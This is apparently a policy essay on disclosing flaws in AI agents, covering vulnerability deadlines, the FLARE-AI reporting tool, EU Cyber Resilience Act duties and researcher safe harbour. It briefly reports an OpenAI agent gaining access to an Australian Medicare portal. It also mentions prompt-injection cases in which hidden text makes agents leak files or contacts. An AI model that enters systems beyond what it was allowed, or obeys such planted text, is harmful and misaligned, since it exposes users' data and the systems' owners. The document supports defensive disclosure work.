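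Anthropic's position is much harder to defend. It tells other developers that a flaw can no longer stay private for 90 days, but the same is true of flaws in Claude Code. Anthropic also controls its own servers, so it can often release a fix without waiting for customers to install anything. Yet the leak that Johann Rehberger reported in October 2025, which later affected Cowork, apparently went unfixed for at least 12 weeks. Anthropic could offer finders the same timetable it gives other developers, with the same exceptions for difficult repairs.

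Finders also need a rule for reports that the developer rejects. When a developer tells Project Zero that it won't fix something, the team publishes the details immediately and treats it as an ordinary bug. Under this rule, Mindgard could have published the flaw it reported in Antigravity as soon as Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". The rule is a good one because it gives developers secrecy only if they accept that there is something to fix.

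### Google's automatic publication of fixed flaws

Google will also publish more of the reports it receives about its own products. It will automatically publish those submitted on or after 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more in its main bounty. It will wait at least 30 days after fixing the flaw and at least seven days after awarding the money. Reports from special events or grants that may involve unreleased products are exempt. Researchers can stay anonymous and suggest edits. Google expects the first reports to appear in early 2027.

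These reports should help researchers learn what a serious flaw looks like, and some customers may use them to check for past attacks. They won't help users during the remediation window, because Google publishes them only after the window closes. People can use a list of open issues to see which feature to avoid today, but other researchers can usually learn much less from it.

The two kinds of publication also have almost no overlap. Google pays nothing for new reports of Antigravity's listed weaknesses, so none of those reports can reach the $10,000 threshold. The threshold will probably exclude most other reports about agents too, if awards are still near the average of roughly $2,000 from the first year of Google's AI bounty. A user who wants to know whether Google has fixed a listed issue would need Google to update the list.

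Project Zero has just dropped its own 30-day wait, which it no longer considers meaningful. Google's bounty staff evidently still think the wait is useful, or at least harmless.

### When a deadline passes without a fix

Rehberger's Month of AI Bugs, a series of write-ups published in August 2025, included the flaws in the code editor Windsurf that later turned up in Antigravity, according to Embrace The Red. He had waited about three months after reporting them, roughly the customary period.

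Publication gave Windsurf's users a chance to protect themselves and warned other companies, but Google still shipped the flaws three months later. Google may have copied the code before August, so its release doesn't show whether Windsurf ever fixed its own editor. But a finder who has published everything has nothing left to threaten a company with, and the company can still ignore him.

The write-ups may also have helped attackers, who could have adapted a Windsurf demonstration to Antigravity as quickly as Rehberger did.

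A 30-day deadline might have worked better here. Rehberger would then have published in June, probably before Google licensed the code, and Google's engineers could have found his reports while examining it. A finder can also keep some pressure on a developer by describing the danger and any precautions first and publishing the demonstration later. Rehberger did something like this with Antigravity by leaving out the attack instructions.

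### Objections to shorter deadlines

The vendors that Project Zero consulted worried that a sudden change would give attackers unfixed flaws to use while the vendors were still learning to work faster. They also feared that they would have to fix the flaws Project Zero found before more serious ones reported by others, and that some vendors would give up. Project Zero responded by introducing the change in stages. It thinks secrecy still has some short-term value, but less than before. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys called the vendors' objection fair but said that "the alternative was letting attackers set the deadline", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*.

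I think the worry about priorities is the strongest of these, partly because Project Zero admits that some vendors already put its reports first. Project Zero refuses to vary its deadline by severity because severity doesn't change how likely attackers are to find a flaw, only how much harm they can do. But a maintainer with too little time should repair the most harmful flaws first, and Anthropic's longer deadline for less serious flaws makes that a little easier.

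Maintainers may not have the staff to meet any deadline. The researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that they would eventually "burn out and give up", and Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks security teams are well past the point where they can "patch faster" (both quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*).

Suppose a project receives 20 valid reports a month and can fix 10, in the order they arrive. After one month it has a backlog of 10, so a new report waits a month to be fixed. After three months the backlog is 30 and the wait is three months. Reports therefore start to miss a 30-day deadline after about one month and a 90-day deadline after about three. The longer deadline postpones the problem by only two months, and the project needs more help or fewer reports to keep up.

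Anthropic has replied to maintainers mostly by offering help. It promises to include a patch or temporary protection where it can, and to agree on a pace before it sends a project many reports. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a similar programme, in which engineers review findings before they reach maintainers. This help is probably worth more to a small project than an extra month of secrecy, provided the patches are good.

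Some maintainers want even less secrecy. Jeremy Stanley, who helps handle security reports for the cloud software OpenStack, was tempted to assume that anyone could find a flaw that an AI tool had found, and to stop keeping such flaws secret. In the same mailing-list discussion, Jacob Bachmeyer added that working in secret takes effort and can delay the patch. ROI AI (2026) quoted both messages in a reply, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, and considered publishing the reports careless. It later complained that OpenStack had made one of ROI AI's serious reports public, and said it would not have reported the flaw had it known this would happen. ROI AI writes from a sales address and may have something to sell, but a project that publishes immediately could well lose reports from people who share its view.

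GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, compromised by cutting its deadline from 90 days to 30 for reports from 1 August 2026, whether or not the finder used AI. Its security coordinator, Michael Catanzaro, had noticed that maintainers usually either fixed a flaw within one to three weeks or missed the deadline, according to Linuxiac's *GNOME Cuts Security Disclosure Deadline From 90 to 30 Days*. If that is typical, the last two months of a 90-day wait achieve very little. But even a short deadline needs someone to track the reports and publish them on time. Catanzaro planned to stop taking new cases on 1 November, and when GNOME announced the change, nobody had agreed to replace him.

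## Who else must be told about a flaw, and what protects the person who reports it?

A disclosure deadline doesn't help users of a product if its maker has never heard of the flaw. Hidden text that misleads a model may mislead every agent built on that model, so a finder who reports it to one developer may leave the others exposed. Researchers have built a tool that can send one report to everyone affected, but nobody has yet measured whether it works. Since September 2026, EU law has required makers of installed software to tell authorities and users about flaws that attackers are exploiting, but not about flaws that are known but not being exploited. Protection for finders is patchy because a developer can make promises only on its own behalf.

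### When one report is not enough

Aonan Guan found that much the same attack worked on three agents on GitHub, made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub itself. A finder with less time might have told only one company, which would not necessarily have told the others. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when several models could have the same flaw.

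One study compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports. Eight had some process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations. Three of those eight were developers' own forms, but having a process doesn't show that a company uses it to warn its rivals.

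Most of the forms ask only for the model's name, or leave further details to a free-text box. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products, such as Cursor. An engineer who learns only that "Claude" followed a hidden instruction can't tell whether the model needs retraining or Cursor needs to change its editor.

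### Proposals for shared reporting

Longpre and several co-authors had proposed a remedy a year earlier in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) summarise it in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. People who find flaws would fill in a standard template and follow agreed rules for testing. A coordination centre would tag each report, and organisations would subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta could subscribe to "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and a government agency to "Impacts: Cybersecurity".

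Subscriptions would help because companies know which models their agents are built on, and a finder often doesn't. But a small company might never hear that the centre exists.

FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, implements part of this plan. Its definition of "flaw" covers vulnerabilities, safety problems and other unwanted effects. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. These answers determine which questions come next. The long version of the form has up to 30 fields, but only six are required.

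Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text in a calendar invitation makes a model leak the user's contacts. In her report, she names the model, describes what happened and chooses categories for the flaw and its effects. She can also add steps to reproduce it, figures on how reliably it works, a session identifier that helps the developer find the logs, and her plans for publication. Of the 12 existing reporting systems, only those of CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had gone public or was about to, although the people who receive reports said they needed this to set priorities.

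FLARE-AI turns the finder's answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. It then suggests recipients, such as the model's developer, CERT/CC and a public database of AI incidents. She can send the report to all of them at once, or download it and send it herself. She therefore decides who learns of the flaw, whereas in the 2025 proposal the centre's tags would largely determine who is told.

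Between June and August 2025, 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commented on early versions of the form for reporting flaws. The security researchers among them used a prototype to report real flaws they had already found. They found some terms confusing, and the form gave them no way to say they didn't know which system a flaw affected. Longpre and colleagues corrected both problems.

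These sessions showed that experts could use the form and revealed where they got stuck. They did not show that FLARE-AI leads to more reports, quicker triage or better coordination, and Longpre and colleagues leave those questions to later research. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports through the tool, but a developer can receive a report and not act on it.

### Cost, false reports and leaks

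Shared reporting costs recipients money. A large developer can connect FLARE-AI's files to its own triage system, while a small one may have to read each report by hand. Longpre and colleagues accept that this could favour bigger companies. FLARE-AI can also email reports, but more than a third of the vendors Piao and colleagues studied had no public address for receiving them.

False reports are probably the more serious objection. If an invalid report goes to 12 developers and each spends two hours trying to reproduce it, it wastes 24 hours of work instead of two. Bounty programmes have started to demand a working proof of concept because AI tools produce so many plausible reports, yet FLARE-AI makes the steps to reproduce a flaw optional. Its designers wanted to avoid discouraging finders. That was sensible in 2025, when the main worry was that people did not report flaws at all, but leaving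 the steps optional looks riskier now.

Security researchers also warned during the consultation that near-identical reports could flood the system, and suggested comparing reports by meaning rather than by exact wording. A better safeguard would be for one organisation, such as CERT/CC, to check a report before the rest receive it. That organisation would need more staff, and the other developers would hear about valid flaws later.

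Sending a report to more recipients also makes a leak more likely. If each of 12 recipients independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 22 per cent. By default FLARE-AI keeps no copies of reports, so attackers can't steal a central collection of unfixed flaws from it, but they could still steal a report from any recipient. Longpre and colleagues therefore describe giving the full technical details only to developers and the public information to public databases.

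Leaks matter less for a model's general weaknesses, which attackers can often guess. A dozen companies may need to know about such a weakness, but if the flaw is a faulty access check in one company's code, no other company needs to hear about it before it is fixed.

### What the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security rules for hardware and software products. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to tell public authorities about flaws that attackers are exploiting and about severe security incidents. This duty covers both new products and those already on the market. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

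*EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, summarizes non-binding guidance on the CRA that the European Commission adopted in July. Under that guidance, the CRA covers software that users download or install, but usually not software that runs on a company's servers. So it probably covers a coding agent installed on a programmer's computer, such as Antigravity, but not ChatGPT in a web browser.

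Remote systems count as part of an installed product if the manufacturer designed them, or had them designed under its responsibility, and the product needs them for one of its functions. Anthropic's servers would therefore probably count as part of Claude Code. Many companies instead build AI into their products through another developer's API or an open model. CMS, another law firm, says the choice between an API and an open model makes little legal difference.

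The duty to report a vulnerability depends on evidence of an attack. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, limits the duty to flaws "known to be currently exploited by a malicious actor". Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* adds that the evidence must be reliable and that an unfixed flaw with no sign of malicious use does not trigger the duty. If the rules had applied in November 2025, Google would not have had to report Antigravity's two listed weaknesses merely because it knew about them or researchers had demonstrated them.

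The reporting period starts when the manufacturer is reasonably certain that someone has exploited the flaw. The manufacturer may investigate first, but must do so as soon as possible. This could make the rule weak for agents, because hijackings are hard to detect. A manufacturer that keeps poor records may never become certain enough to have to report.

Suppose a manufacturer becomes reasonably certain at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027 that criminals are exploiting its agent, and releases a fix on 20 March.

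| Latest time | What the manufacturer must send |
|---|---|
| 2 March, 9 a.m. | An early warning that names the EU countries where it knows the product is available |
| 4 March, 9 a.m. | A fuller notification with a first assessment, the measures taken so far and any steps users can take |
| 3 April | A final report, due 14 days after the fix |

The final report on a severe incident is due one month after the fuller notification. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after the release of a "corrective or mitigating measure", according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). A partial fix for prompt injection is arguably a mitigating measure, so the final report could fall due while the attack still sometimes works.

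Manufacturers file these reports on a website that ENISA runs. Each report goes to a national incident response team, usually in the country where the manufacturer has its main EU establishment, and that team passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is available. For a popular coding agent, that could mean every EU country. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, the first team may delay passing a report on for good security reasons. The website doesn't yet accept voluntary reports, so a developer can't use it to warn authorities about a flaw that nobody has exploited.

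Manufacturers must also tell affected users and, where appropriate, all users, once they become aware of the exploitation or incident. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* gives no deadline in hours for this notice, and the duty applies even if there is no fix yet. The law therefore already requires a limited form of early disclosure for exploited flaws in installed software.

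The duties that begin in December 2027 may matter more to finders. Longpre and colleagues note that the CRA requires software manufacturers to adopt a coordinated disclosure process, which should give finders an address for reporting flaws at some of the AI vendors that don't have one.

The CRA will also require products, where applicable, to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market. A developer that launches an agent with a public list of unfixed weaknesses could be publishing evidence that it broke this requirement. This might lead some developers to fix the weaknesses before launch and others to keep the list private. Under the Commission's guidance, a manufacturer that can't adequately address a risk may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose, which makes it harder to rely on a warning alone.

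### Known flaws, exploited flaws and serious incidents

Several laws use similar names for quite different events. A "severe incident" under the CRA concerns the security of a product, such as an attacker taking over the channel through which a manufacturer delivers updates. An incident can also be severe if it could have had such an effect but didn't.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" mostly by real-world harm. The term covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to report these incidents once the rules for such systems apply. An ordinary coding agent would not normally be high-risk.

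California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a third term, "critical safety incident", which includes the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if someone is injured as a result. Developers of the most powerful models normally have 15 days to report such an incident to the state.

| What has happened | Example | Whom the developer must tell |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw is known but nobody has exploited it | A researcher shows that an installed agent can leak files | Nobody, under the CRA's reporting rules |
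| Attackers are exploiting a flaw | Criminals use the same leak against customers | National response teams, ENISA and affected users |
| A severe incident under the CRA | An attacker takes over the update channel | National response teams, ENISA and affected users |
| A serious incident under the EU AI Act | A high-risk AI system causes a death | The national authority |
| A critical safety incident in California | The theft of model weights leads to an injury | The state's emergency services office |

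One event can fall into several rows, and the Commission has not yet clarified how the CRA and the AI Act overlap, though it may issue guidance later. A flaw can also remain in the first row for years. These laws therefore do little to settle whether a developer should publish a weakness it knows about but has not seen anyone exploit.

### OpenAI's notice to the Australian government

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days after the discovery and roughly 10 to 14 weeks after the access.

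Publishing a flaw reveals it to everyone, including attackers, so there can be good reasons to wait for a fix. A private notice goes to the affected organisation, which can check its own logs, close any gap in its defences and decide whether it needs to warn the people whose records it holds. Attackers learn nothing from the notice unless someone leaks it.

The arguments for delaying publication therefore don't justify waiting weeks to tell the Australian government. OpenAI may have needed time to work out what its agent had done, but it could have sent a short warning first and the details later. The CRA's 24-hour and 72-hour reports follow the same pattern. The CRA probably did not apply, since the event concerned an agent's conduct towards an Australian system and not an exploited flaw in a product sold in the EU.

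Telling the public first would also have been a mistake, because other people might have tried to get into the portal before its owner could respond. In a case like this, whoever finds the flaw should tell the affected organisation immediately and can tell the public later.

### What safe harbour covers

To find a flaw, a researcher often has to do something the company's terms of service forbid. The company could close her account or sue her, and in some countries she could be prosecuted for unauthorised access.

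In a typical safe harbour, the company agrees to treat testing within its rules as authorised, not to sue over it, and to waive any terms of service that would prohibit it. This matters legally because anti-hacking laws usually depend on whether the system's owner permitted the access. A separate US law restricts breaking the technical locks on copyrighted software. The US Copyright Office has made exemptions for research, but Longpre and colleagues describe them as limited.

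Promises not to sue are a poor fit for model safety testing. A researcher checking whether a model will help someone make a weapon has to ask much the same questions as a person who wants to make one. Automated monitoring may suspend her account before anyone reads her report, and a promise not to sue does not restore the account. A safe harbour for this work needs to cover suspension too, or at least offer a quick appeal to a person who can reverse it.

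A security policy's safe harbour may not cover jailbreak tests. If it protects research into vulnerabilities and the policy says that jailbreaks are not vulnerabilities, the researcher has no clear promise to rely on. She also may not know in advance how the company will classify her work. Anthropic, for example, first ruled that Johann Rehberger's report about Claude was out of scope, then reversed that decision.

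Researchers in OpenAI's and Anthropic's private safety programmes have permission to attack the models, but a researcher who tests independently and publishes the results has much weaker protection. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the 2025 proposal for shared reporting would extend safe harbour to AI testers who follow good-faith rules.

Developers have some reason to hesitate to protect researchers, since anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be doing research. Developers could ask testers to register an account beforehand and promptly report what they find. Registration would rule out anonymous testing, but it would let a developer distinguish most researchers from criminals without deciding which questions researchers may study.

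### What a developer cannot promise

A developer can authorize testing only on its own systems. To test whether an agent leaks email, a researcher may need a mailbox from one company, a website hosted by another and a project on GitHub. The agent's developer can't waive those companies' terms or consent on behalf of other users whose data the test might expose. The researcher can reduce the risk by using only accounts and data she has created for the test.

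When several developers receive the same report, one developer's safe harbour doesn't bind the others. A researcher's description of how she reproduced a flaw in 12 products may also show 12 companies that she broke their terms. FLARE-AI's form originally had a field called "Policy violations", which Longpre and colleagues renamed "Potential policy violations" after hearing that the old label seemed to make the reporter admit wrongdoing. The new label is better, but a hostile company could still use what she writes under it against her. The form also makes contact details optional. Leaving them out protects her more, but recipients then can't ask her questions or easily pay her.

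A developer can't stop prosecutors from bringing charges either, though saying that it authorised the testing would usually help. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. That policy doesn't bind state or foreign prosecutors, and it concerns security research, so it may not cover someone who tests only what a model will say.

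Some evidence is illegal to possess, whatever the finder's motive. If an image model produces child sexual abuse material, saving the image or attaching it to a report may itself be a crime. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database gave finders guidance about this. FLARE-AI stops such a report and directs the finder to the appropriate authorities.
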